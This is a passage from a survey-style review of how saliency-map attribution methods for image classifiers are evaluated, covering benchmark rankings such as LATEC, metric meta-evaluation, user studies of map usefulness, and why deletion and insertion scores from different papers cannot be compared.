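The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, with 11 metrics for faithfulness, 6 for stability and 3 for the simplicity of the map. It uses 27 models, three architectures for each of nine datasets (three of images, three of 3D scans and three of point clouds). It covers 7,560 combinations in all.

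Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. Three methods based on Shapley values passed this test in most cases. On image data, occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT passed in only about 27% of cases, and about 10% would pass by chance. The table shows some of the ranks on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Expected Gradients is the version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baseline images, and LRP attention combines attention weights with LRP.

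| Method | Region perturbation | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 |

Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, which removes whole squares as occlusion does, but fifteenth on deletion. LIME ranks near the bottom on almost every metric. That agreement is some evidence against LIME's maps, but weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all of these metrics alter the image and so share the problem of out-of-distribution images.

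LATEC's rankings mostly held across datasets and architectures within one type of input, but not between types. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16 out of 17 on images but 6 out of 14 on point clouds, which have far fewer input values. The main exceptions within one type of input were LRP and the class activation methods. Two of those methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, also accounted for most of the instability that Nishankar and colleagues found between backbones, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. LATEC also includes only one transformer for images, and none with the linear attention on which Grad-CAM failed.

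### Stability and sparseness

Researchers often report two other kinds of score besides faithfulness. Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues' work on infidelity, measures one of these, stability. The evaluator makes small random changes to an image, computes a new map each time and reports the largest change in the map. A lower score means the map is more stable.

Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. A map with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an index of 0, and one with 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an index of 0.75, the highest possible for four values. Higher is better, on the assumption that a short explanation is easier to understand.

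A constant map has perfect max-sensitivity because it never changes. In Stassin and colleagues' tests, the fixed central spot did very well on this metric. It did badly on sparseness because the spot was large, but a map that always marked only the top left pixel would be perfect on both without using the image. Stability isn't always desirable, because a faithful map has to change if a small change to the image makes the network rely on something else.

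Coarse maps may be somewhat more stable because each cell averages over a large area, but the evidence is mixed. Nishankar and colleagues found that attention rollout was consistently stable although it located objects poorly. In LATEC, however, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ ranked only 12th, 13th and 15th on max-sensitivity for images.

Coarse maps tend to score poorly on sparseness and similar metrics, even though viewers may find them simpler. Klein and colleagues explain that these metrics treat every pixel separately. Nine bright pixels have the same Gini index whether they form one square or lie scattered across the picture. Methods that mark few pixels, such as LRP, therefore rank as simple, while Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, ranks as complex. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and advise caution with these scores.

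Stassin and colleagues found redundant pairs of metrics. Sparseness and complexity, which measures the entropy of the map, had a tau between 0.94 and 1.0. Max-sensitivity and its average version had a tau between 0.88 and 1.0. Using only one metric from each pair saves computation, but their agreement doesn't show that either is valid, since both can share the same fault.

### Scoring a metric by how it responds to change

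Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tried to find out which metrics deserve more trust. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. A good metric should hardly react to minor changes and react strongly to disruptive ones. MetaQuantus gives it four marks between 0 and 1:

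- whether its scores have a similar distribution before and after a minor change;
- whether their distribution differs after a disruptive change;
- how often a method keeps its rank after a minor change;
- how often a map's score gets worse after a disruptive change.

A metric's overall mark is the average of the four. On ImageNet, pixel flipping got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48. Faithfulness correlation did worst on the third mark, with 0.34 and 0.33 for the two kinds of noise. Hedström and colleagues compared only three attribution methods on ImageNet, so a metric that ranked them at random would score 0.33. This fits with Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, in which faithfulness correlation failed to separate the methods.

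The overall mark is hard to interpret, though. Its first component is the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the old and new scores. If minor noise causes no systematic shift, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Most metrics did score around 0.5 on this component, which suggests that even an excellent metric would get an overall mark nearer 0.87 than 1.

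The fourth component assumes that a valid faithfulness metric should give an attribution method a lower score on a damaged network than on a trained one. This is debatable, because a method that faithfully explains the trained network may explain the damaged one just as faithfully. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can test only reliability, not validity.

### One property measured badly, or several properties?

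One possible explanation for the disagreement is that all faithfulness metrics are meant to measure the same quantity, but each does so with some error. If so, better fills and more images should bring their results closer together. Rong and colleagues' less visible fill brought MoRF and LeRF closer together on CIFAR-10, but not on Food-101.

Shanklin and colleagues defend the other reading, arguing that "faithfulness" is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a heatmap has no single definite meaning to check. It could mean that the prediction depends on the bright pixels, that those pixels are enough to support the prediction, or that the map's values match the changes in output. Two metrics can therefore measure their own targets perfectly and still rank the same maps in opposite orders.

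Metrics can differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. For deletion, the evaluator removes more and more of the top-ranked pixels, measures how far the output falls for each altered image, and takes the mean.

| Metric | Altered images | Assessment of each image | Combination |
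|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (AOPC) | Top-ranked pixels removed | Fall in output | Mean |
| Insertion | Only top-ranked pixels visible | Height of output | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared error of the predicted fall | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of pixels removed | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the map's values | Correlation |

The evaluator should then justify each choice by how people will use the explanation. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its logo in the corner of a scan affects a diagnosis. The evaluator should replace the logo with ordinary background, because the hospital will never black out the corner. If the hospital cares only whether the diagnosis changes, the evaluator should record that instead of a small fall in probability. And if a single wrong diagnosis is serious, the worst case may matter more than the mean.

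Shanklin and colleagues work through a real case outside computer vision, the notices US lenders must send to explain why they refused someone credit. Researchers at one bank proposed using Shapley values to choose which reasons to list. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Each of the first two factors gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones.

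That notice is poor for an applicant who wants to know the most useful thing to correct, but reasonable for someone who wants to divide up responsibility for the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports some choices, such as comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but does not settle how to treat such combinations. Their approach can therefore narrow the choice of metric, but it will not always leave only one.

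The evidence supports two explanations for why the metrics disagree: some measure different things, and some measure the same thing imperfectly. Deletion and insertion measure different things, so some disagreement between them would remain even with perfect measurement. But no sensible use of an explanation calls for a random map, so when pixel flipping ranks one highly, the measurement is faulty. Disagreement caused by the choice of fill, the value that replaces a missing pixel, could be of either kind, as Shanklin and colleagues note. If the explanation's intended use determines the fill, metrics with different fills measure different things. Otherwise, the fills are imperfect ways of removing the same information.

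### Can the ranks be averaged?

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each metric, then reporting each method's mean rank and the standard deviation of its ranks. If all the metrics measure one property with independent errors, the mean should be more accurate than any single rank. However, many of the errors are shared, and groups of similar metrics get extra weight in the mean. For example, LATEC counts pixel flipping and deletion separately, although some researchers use the two names for the same test.

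The 3D scans in LATEC show a more extreme case, in which three of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods identically, largely in the order the results table lists them. This looks more like tied or missing scores than real agreement, but these three metrics still make up three elevenths of every mean rank.

If the metrics measure different properties, averaging can hide the information a user needs. Suppose three maps get these ranks:

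| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Mean rank | Mean rank with deletion counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three maps look equally good by mean rank, although B is clearly the best choice for someone who wants to know which pixels are enough to support the prediction. Adding a second version of deletion moves A into first place but provides no new evidence about which pixels are enough.

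Averaging across different kinds of quality is even harder to justify. On images, Expected Gradients did very well on most of LATEC's faithfulness metrics but came last on all three simplicity metrics. Its overall rank would depend on how many metrics of each kind the evaluator included. Klein and colleagues avoid this by keeping faithfulness, stability and simplicity separate, and they treat a high standard deviation as a sign that the individual metrics need a closer look.

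Some averaging is compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' view. A developer who has chosen deletion but has no reason to prefer one of several plausible fills can still answer their question with the mean over those fills, and can use the spread to see how much the answer depends on the fill.

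## Do higher scores mean explanations that help people?

Many papers present attribution methods as a way to help people understand a model, but the metrics described so far don't require anyone to use the maps. A map's usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a particular task, such as noticing a wrong label. A faithful map can be too confusing to be useful, while a map made without the model can still help by drawing a viewer's attention to the right part of the picture.

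### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay people online. Each person saw 30 images with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was correct. One group got no explanation. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label), or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. Another control group saw maps from a salient-object detector, a separate network that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

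A third of the test images had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the classifier mislabeled because of tiny changes made to them. The table shows the participants' average accuracy in percent.

| Explanation shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
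| Three training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On the dog images, every group scored below the roughly 67% accuracy that someone would get by rejecting every label. On ImageNet, the training images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another.

Heatmaps look better when the unaltered images are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. With this weighting, the classifier alone, using a fixed confidence threshold for accepting its labels, was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.77% of the time. But the salient-object maps also beat the classifier alone by at least about 6 points, so a map can help without explaining the classifier. Part of the gain from the other maps may come from people being more willing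 to accept labels, since accepting is usually right when most labels are correct.

For the correctly labelled images, Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy on each image with the map's pointing game result and its IoU, the overlap with the annotated box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog images, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. These figures probably understate the relationship, because only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, which makes the accuracy averages noisy and pulls the correlations towards zero. The study did not test deletion or insertion scores.

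In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, the workers' judgments would have been right 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

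In the main task, workers saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the correct class. Guessing would give 25%.

| Grad-CAM maps | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

Workers may have just chosen the most convincing map, a strategy that works only when the classifier is right. There was no group without maps, because its workers would have had nothing to choose between. The results therefore can't show how much a map adds for someone who can also see the label. *HIVE* also reports near-zero correlations between workers' confidence in a prediction and the map's scores on IoU and both versions of the pointing game.

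*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales. This criticism applies mainly to HIVE's tests of explanations that compare an image with stored examples, and applies less to tasks where people choose between four heatmaps.

Good maps might fail to expose mistakes for a simpler reason. A classifier that confuses two species of bird may rely on the wing both when it is right and when it is wrong. A faithful map would mark the wing in both cases, and both would count as hits in the pointing game, but a viewer could not tell from either map whether the label was correct.

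### Predicting what the model will do

A fairer test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online workers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. One group saw no maps. The others saw maps while studying but not during the test, so a map could help only by teaching them something about how the model behaves. One of these groups was a control, which saw maps of visually striking areas made without the model.

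Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per group. The first used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape, and the third used two species of fox that a ResNet-50 often confuses. Half the predictions shown for the huskies and foxes were wrong, so people could not rely only on knowing the animals.

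The score, called utility, is a group's average accuracy over the three sessions divided by that of the group without maps. On the husky task, the group with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% and the group without maps 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
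| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was joint worst of the six methods on huskies and joint best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a model that uses a large background, while fine maps suit one that uses veins and leaf edges. If so, no single score can predict how useful a method will be on every task.

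Utility showed no clear relationship with deletion scores, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Insertion and μ-fidelity predicted utility no better. This is the most direct evidence against using these scores to choose a map for people, but it covers only six methods, so even a rank correlation of 0.8 within one task would not be statistically significant. The paper also suggests that too much focus on faithfulness makes explanations less useful. That goes beyond the data, since nobody made a method more faithful and then measured whether it became less useful.

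Colin and colleagues explain the failure on foxes by noting that a heatmap shows which regions the model used but not which features within them. If an ear is highlighted, a viewer can't tell whether its length, colour or shape mattered. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and they suggest that heatmaps stop helping above some level of similarity. The foxes scored high, between 0.378 and 0.410 depending on the method. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves and still helped, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

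### Maps for radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists, but no radiologist used the maps to make a diagnosis. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group marked the same X-rays as a human control. The main comparison covers only findings that the network detected, to avoid penalising maps for the network's misses.

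Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its highest point landed on the marked finding 29.4% less often, in relative terms, than the point chosen by the control group. The gap was larger for small findings and complicated shapes. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

These results matter to a doctor who wants a map to locate a lesion, because agreement with the markings is nearly the same as usefulness for that purpose. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, since Saporta and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the network or the attribution method was at fault. People's markings and the evidence a model uses can also overlap without being the same. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting regions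 that people had marked affected a classifier much more than deleting random regions of the same size. Deleting the regions covered by some masks that matched people's choices less well affected it even more, perhaps partly because those masks were larger.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they may have improved partly because they had already seen the images. A second reading without maps would have separated the two effects. The maps also matched the marked lesions unusually well, with a mean IoU of 0.72, so they may have helped by pointing out lesions, whether or not they explained the network correctly.

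Such a clear benefit is not typical. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps can help, but often have no effect or even worsen performance. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. In tasks where people judged the image, the maps usually helped only when the AI was right, which is worrying for a doctor who needs protection from its mistakes. The results also depended heavily on what the maps were compared with.

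### Does a weak correlation refute a metric?

A defender of deletion scores can reply that a faithful map may help a developer even if it doesn't help a layperson. A map that highlights the grass behind a cow may confuse someone who only wants to know whether the label is right, but it would show a developer that the model is using the background as a shortcut. The output may depend on the highlighted pixels even if the map doesn't help an online worker.

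This reply is right that a weak correlation does not invalidate a metric, because whether a map helps depends on the task, the viewer and how easy the map is to read, as well as on its faithfulness. A strong correlation would not validate a metric either, since the salient-object maps helped some people even though they contained no information about the classifier.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, defends a closer link between faithfulness and usefulness. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that definition, Colin and colleagues came close to measuring faithfulness, and their results would be evidence against the deletion metric. However, the observer could also be a program, which could use every number in a map, while a person who has studied 15 images may miss most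 of what the map contains.

The claim that developers benefit also needs evidence. The husky task is encouraging because three kinds of map helped participants discover a shortcut. But the participants were lay people, and deletion scores poorly predicted which maps would help them. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on their label-checking task. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, compared with 76.67% for the six who saw similar training images. The groups were tiny, no group worked without explanations, and the task didn't involve finding a shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a debugging experiment in which people relied mainly on the predicted labels instead of the maps. A better test would give developers several networks, some with a planted shortcut, and record how often they found it with each attribution method.

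### Which claims need evidence from people?

A claim about the model doesn't need evidence from people. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) sets a test for maps that explain a detector of AI-made pictures. A map passes only if deleting the area it highlights changes the detector's logit more than deleting the area chosen by the best of three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map. Passing supports the claim that the detector depends on that area, whether or not anyone can make sense of the map.

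Claims about stability can also be tested without users, but claims about the network itself should be tested with more than one attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the maps of chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning. With Layer-CAM, InceptionV3's maps changed less than DenseNet201's (overlap of 0.777 versus 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's maps changed more (0.643 versus 0.690).

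Only studies with people can support claims about what people understand, prefer or can do. *ConEx* (2026), for example, describes its maps as more intuitive to users than earlier ones. Its good deletion and insertion scores can't support that claim, because both are computed without users.

Ratings can show that people like a map or find it plausible, but a claim that the map helps them needs different evidence. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps of chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 X-rays had been classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether the maps would help a clinician catch an error. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. More trust is an improvement only if people don't also trust wrong classifications more.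 The workers in HIVE accepted most of the wrong classifications, and they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

Even a performance test can measure the wrong ability. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked participants to name an object from an image that showed only the parts highlighted by a map. This measures whether people can recognise the object from those parts. For example, a map that highlights a cow would score well even if the classifier had used the grass around it. To show that maps help people understand a classifier, researchers need a task that depends on how the classifier behaves. They also need two comparison groups, one that sees no maps and one that sees maps made without the classifier.

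## Why can scores from different papers not be compared?

Most papers that introduce an attribution method include a table of scores in which the new method beats its rivals. Readers can't combine scores from several such tables into one ranking, because a score depends heavily on how each team ran the test. RISE's deletion score, for example, ranges from 0.028 to 0.484 across six papers.

### One method in six papers

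Petsiuk and colleagues originally reported a deletion score of 0.1076 and an insertion score of 0.7267 for RISE with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, reported 0.044 and 0.50, also on ImageNet. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, compared RISE with their own method and got a deletion score of 0.28 for RISE. On bird photographs, Gomez and colleagues got 0.0279, while Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, got 0.1727. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, got 0.315 with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels.

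| Paper | Network and images | Fill for deletion | Start for insertion | Removed per step | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Constant | Blur, width not stated | Not stated | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | Constant | Blur, width not stated | Not stated | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| Bodria and colleagues | VGG-16, 100 from ImageNet | Black | Blur, width not stated | Not stated | 0.044 | 0.50 |
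| Englebert and colleagues | ResNet-50, 2,000 from ImageNet | Blur | Blur | 224 pixels (0.4%) | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Gomez and colleagues | ResNet-50, birds | Black | Blur, width not stated | One cell of the map | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
| Zhang, Yin and Lee | ResNet-50, 500 from a bird dataset | Blur, width not stated | Blur, width not stated | 1.8% | 0.1727 | 0.3549 |
| Sahar and colleagues | DINOv2, 500 from ImageNet | Not stated | Not stated | 2% | 0.315 | 0.758 |
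| Sahar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, 500 from ImageNet | Not stated | Not stated | 2% | 0.484 | 0.734 |

The gap between the RISE scores reported by Petsiuk's team and Englebert's team is the easiest to explain. Both used a ResNet-50 from the PyTorch model zoo, but Englebert's team filled removed pixels with a blur, which leaves some of the evidence in place. The deletion score rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The insertion score, for which both teams started from a blurred image, fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. Englebert's team also used 6,000 random masks instead of 8,000, but this probably made little difference because RISE's scores hardly varied between runs.

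The survey's scores are harder to explain. Bodria and colleagues used VGG-16, so their scores should be compared with the original VGG-16 scores of 0.0980 for deletion and 0.6663 for insertion, instead of the better-known ResNet-50 scores. Their deletion score is still less than half the original, and their insertion score is 0.17 lower. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, even though they tested only 100 images. They report spreads of 0.05 for deletion and 0.26 for insertion. If these are standard deviations across images, the standard errors are about 0.005 and 0.026, and each gap is more than six times its standard error.

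Bodria and colleagues also describe their curve as tracking accuracy, not probability, but that would raise the scores. When Schinagl and colleagues compared the two, the accuracy curves had more area for every method they tested. A stronger blur could have lowered the survey's insertion score, and a different target class could have lowered both scores, but Bodria and colleagues state neither the blur width nor the class.

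A single conversion factor would not make the scores comparable, because different methods' scores shift in different directions. RISE's deletion score on VGG-16 improved from 0.098 in the original paper to 0.044 in the survey, while Grad-CAM's worsened from 0.109 to 0.139. Grad-CAM's insertion score fell from 0.61 to 0.21.

The two bird tests used the same dataset and architecture, yet one deletion score is six times the other. Gomez and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with black, while Zhang, Yin and Lee used a blur, which probably explains much of the difference. It doesn't explain the gap between the insertion scores, 0.18 and 0.35, because both insertion tests started from a blurred image. The blur widths may differ, and each team used its own trained network. Zhang, Yin and Lee's method explains misclassified images, but they don't say whether their 500 test images were misclassified,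 or whether the curve tracks the wrong class or the right one.

For the transformers, the network accounts for part of the difference. Within the same paper, RISE's deletion score was 0.315 on DINOv2 and 0.484 on ViT-B/16, with standard errors below 0.02. But the protocol or the weights must matter too, because scores also differ between tests that both use ImageNet and ViT-B/16. ViT-CX, another attribution method, had a deletion score of 0.544 in Sahar and colleagues' test and between 0.149 and 0.213 in Schinagl and colleagues' test, depending on the fill. Without knowing Sahar and colleagues' fill, a reader can't tell what caused a difference this large.

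### The choices that change a score

An evaluator has to make at least eleven choices before computing a deletion or insertion score.

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Fill and blur width | A weak blur leaves evidence in place, which raises both curves |
| Pixels or patches per step | Large steps follow the curve less closely |
| Share of the image removed | Stopping early leaves out the low end of the deletion curve |
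| Probability or logit | A probability also depends on the other classes, and a logit has no upper limit |
| Division by the starting or maximum value | Images on which the classifier is unsure count for more |
| Predicted or true class | On misclassified images, the true class starts with a low probability |
| Misclassified images kept or dropped | Dropping them usually raises both curves |
| Selection of images | Images with confident predictions leave more area under both curves |
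| Checkpoint | Two sets of weights for one architecture can differ in confidence |
| Resizing | Enlarging a coarse map determines the order of the pixels within each cell |
| Absolute or signed values | Absolute values move pixels that count against the class up the ranking |

The step size and the stopping point can also change the score, even when the map and the model stay the same. In the earlier four-patch example, Map 1 had a deletion score of 0.265. If the evaluator removes two patches at a time, the curve has only three points (0.90, 0.15 and 0.02) and the score becomes 0.305. If the evaluator removes one patch at a time but stops after two, the average height of the curve is 0.46. With 50 steps or more, the error from the step size is usually small, but stopping early still has a large effect.

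In tests by Schinagl and colleagues, the choice of fill and the choice of class each changed the insertion score of their own method, AHA, by more than the 0.027 gap between AHA and TIS, the best rival on insertion. AHA scored 0.569 with a black fill, 0.599 with the mean colour and 0.666 with a blur. Averaged over the three fills, it scored 0.611 for the predicted class and 0.566 for the true class.

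They also ran the same methods under two protocols, and the ranking changed. The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the three fills. The second followed the protocol of MDA, one of the methods compared, which keeps only five high-confidence images per class and starts insertion from a blur adapted to each image. On insertion, TIS scored 0.638 and MDA 0.611 in the main test, but TIS scored 0.761 and MDA 0.856 under MDA's protocol. AHA without its extra optimisation steps also moved from behind TIS to well ahead of it.

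The two protocols differ in both images and fill, so the reversal can't be attributed to either alone. For deletion, the fill can be held constant, because MDA's protocol uses black and Schinagl and colleagues list their results for black separately. TIS's deletion score rose from 0.121 to 0.196, and MDA's from 0.134 to 0.232. Most of that increase probably comes from the selection of images, because a confident prediction starts from a higher probability.

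### Dividing the curve can reverse an order

Gomez and colleagues divide each curve by its highest value before computing the area under it. They present this step as part of the deletion and insertion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, but the algorithms published in their RISE paper don't include it. Two papers can therefore both report a "deletion score" but use different formulas.

The division can also change which map scores better. Suppose an image has four patches and the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.60.

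| Map | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Deletion score | Divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Map 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Map 1 has the better deletion score before the division, but Map 2 has the better score after it. The patch that Map 2 ranks first counted against the class, so removing it raises the probability. Ranking it first is a mistake in a deletion test, but it raises the maximum to 0.80, and dividing by a larger maximum gives a lower, better score.

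Dividing by the starting value instead can't reverse the order of the two maps on a single image, because both start at 0.60. It can still reverse the order of two averages over many images, because it gives more weight to images on which the classifier was unsure.

Dividing by the maximum probability doesn't explain why Gomez and colleagues' scores are so low. That maximum is never above 1, so the division either increases the area or leaves it unchanged. Without the division, RISE's score of 0.0279 would be the same or lower.

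### What papers choose to report

Even when a paper describes its protocol fully, one problem that remains is its choice of competing methods. RISE's original table includes only three. Sahar and colleagues compare ADAPT-CAM, their variant of class activation mapping, with six methods on each network, but they include RISE only on the transformers, so readers can't tell from the results whether ADAPT-CAM beats RISE on ResNet-50.

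Scores also depend on the settings used for competing methods. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks for RISE by experiment, 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but ran LIME with its code's default of 1,000 samples. LIME might have done better with more. Using default settings is common and lets others repeat the test, but a default that suits one network may not suit another.

Sahar and colleagues used the recommended settings for every competing method. For the class activation methods on transformers, they took the features from the patch tokens at the output of the last block. But a standard ViT-B/16 classifies from a separate class token, so the patch tokens at that point no longer affect the output and their gradients are zero. Either the network or the layer must have differed from this description, and the choice could greatly affect Grad-CAM's score.

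Many tables give averages without any measure of uncertainty. Sahar and colleagues include standard errors, which makes their results easier to judge. On ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM scored 0.530 for insertion and Score-CAM scored 0.523, with standard errors of about 0.012. For deletion, where lower is better, ADAPT-CAM scored 0.084 and EigenCAM scored 0.088. Both leads are within one standard error. The paper fairly calls these results competitive in its discussion, but its conclusion says that ADAPT-CAM outperforms established methods on all four metrics.

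Zhang, Yin and Lee give no standard errors. Their method, FG-VCE, scores 1.7 percentage points higher than FG-CAM on insertion with ResNet-50 on bird images. If scores varied as much across their 500 images as they did across Sahar and colleagues' images, each average would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The lead could still be real, since both methods explained the same images and comparing them image by image would be more precise, but we can't tell from the table alone. Schinagl and colleagues also omit standard errors from their main table, but with 50,000 images the sampling error should be only about 0.001.

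Scores for the same method and model can differ even within one paper. ADAPT-CAM's insertion score on DenseNet-121 is 0.582 in the main results and 0.674 in an experiment that removes its components one at a time. The main results used 500 images and the experiment used 250, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.09. Every weakened version in the experiment scores at least 0.624, which is higher than the complete method's score in the main results.

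In Zhang, Yin and Lee's paper, FG-VCE has a deletion score of 10.27% in one table and 9.27% in another, while its other two scores are the same in both. The difference is probably a misprint, but it changes whether one of FG-VCE's modules appears to help. Without that module, the score is 10.14%, which is worse than 9.27% but slightly better than 10.27%.

Researchers can also choose which metrics to report. Suppose a new method and its six rivals are equally good, so each has a one-in-seven chance of coming first on any metric. With four independent metrics, the new method has a 46% chance of coming first on at least one, since 1 − (6/7)⁴ ≈ 0.46. Real metrics are partly related, which lowers this figure, but a paper that reports only the metric on which its method did best can still make an ordinary method look superior.

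Both papers report their weaker results. Sahar and colleagues acknowledge that RISE beat ADAPT-CAM on deletion for one transformer and a dataset of flowers. But ADAPT-CAM's largest leads on ResNet-50 are on average drop (19.1%, compared with 41.2% for the runner-up) and increase in confidence. Both metrics give better scores to maps that leave much of the image visible, and Sahar and colleagues don't report how much ADAPT-CAM's maps leave visible.

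Zhang, Yin and Lee add their own metric, the compact activation score, which is higher for maps that concentrate a large contribution in few cells. Their method, FG-VCE, ranks first on this score in all four combinations of network and dataset, but in only five of eight comparisons on insertion and deletion. Compactness is a reasonable goal for a method meant to pick out small details such as a bird's head, but ranking first on a score designed for that goal is weaker evidence than ranking first on one that others chose.

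### What a single table can still tell a reader

When one team runs every method on the same network and images, with the same fill and steps, the scores no longer differ because of the protocol. They then show which maps ordered the pixels better under those conditions, provided the gaps are larger than the sampling error and the competing methods had suitable settings.

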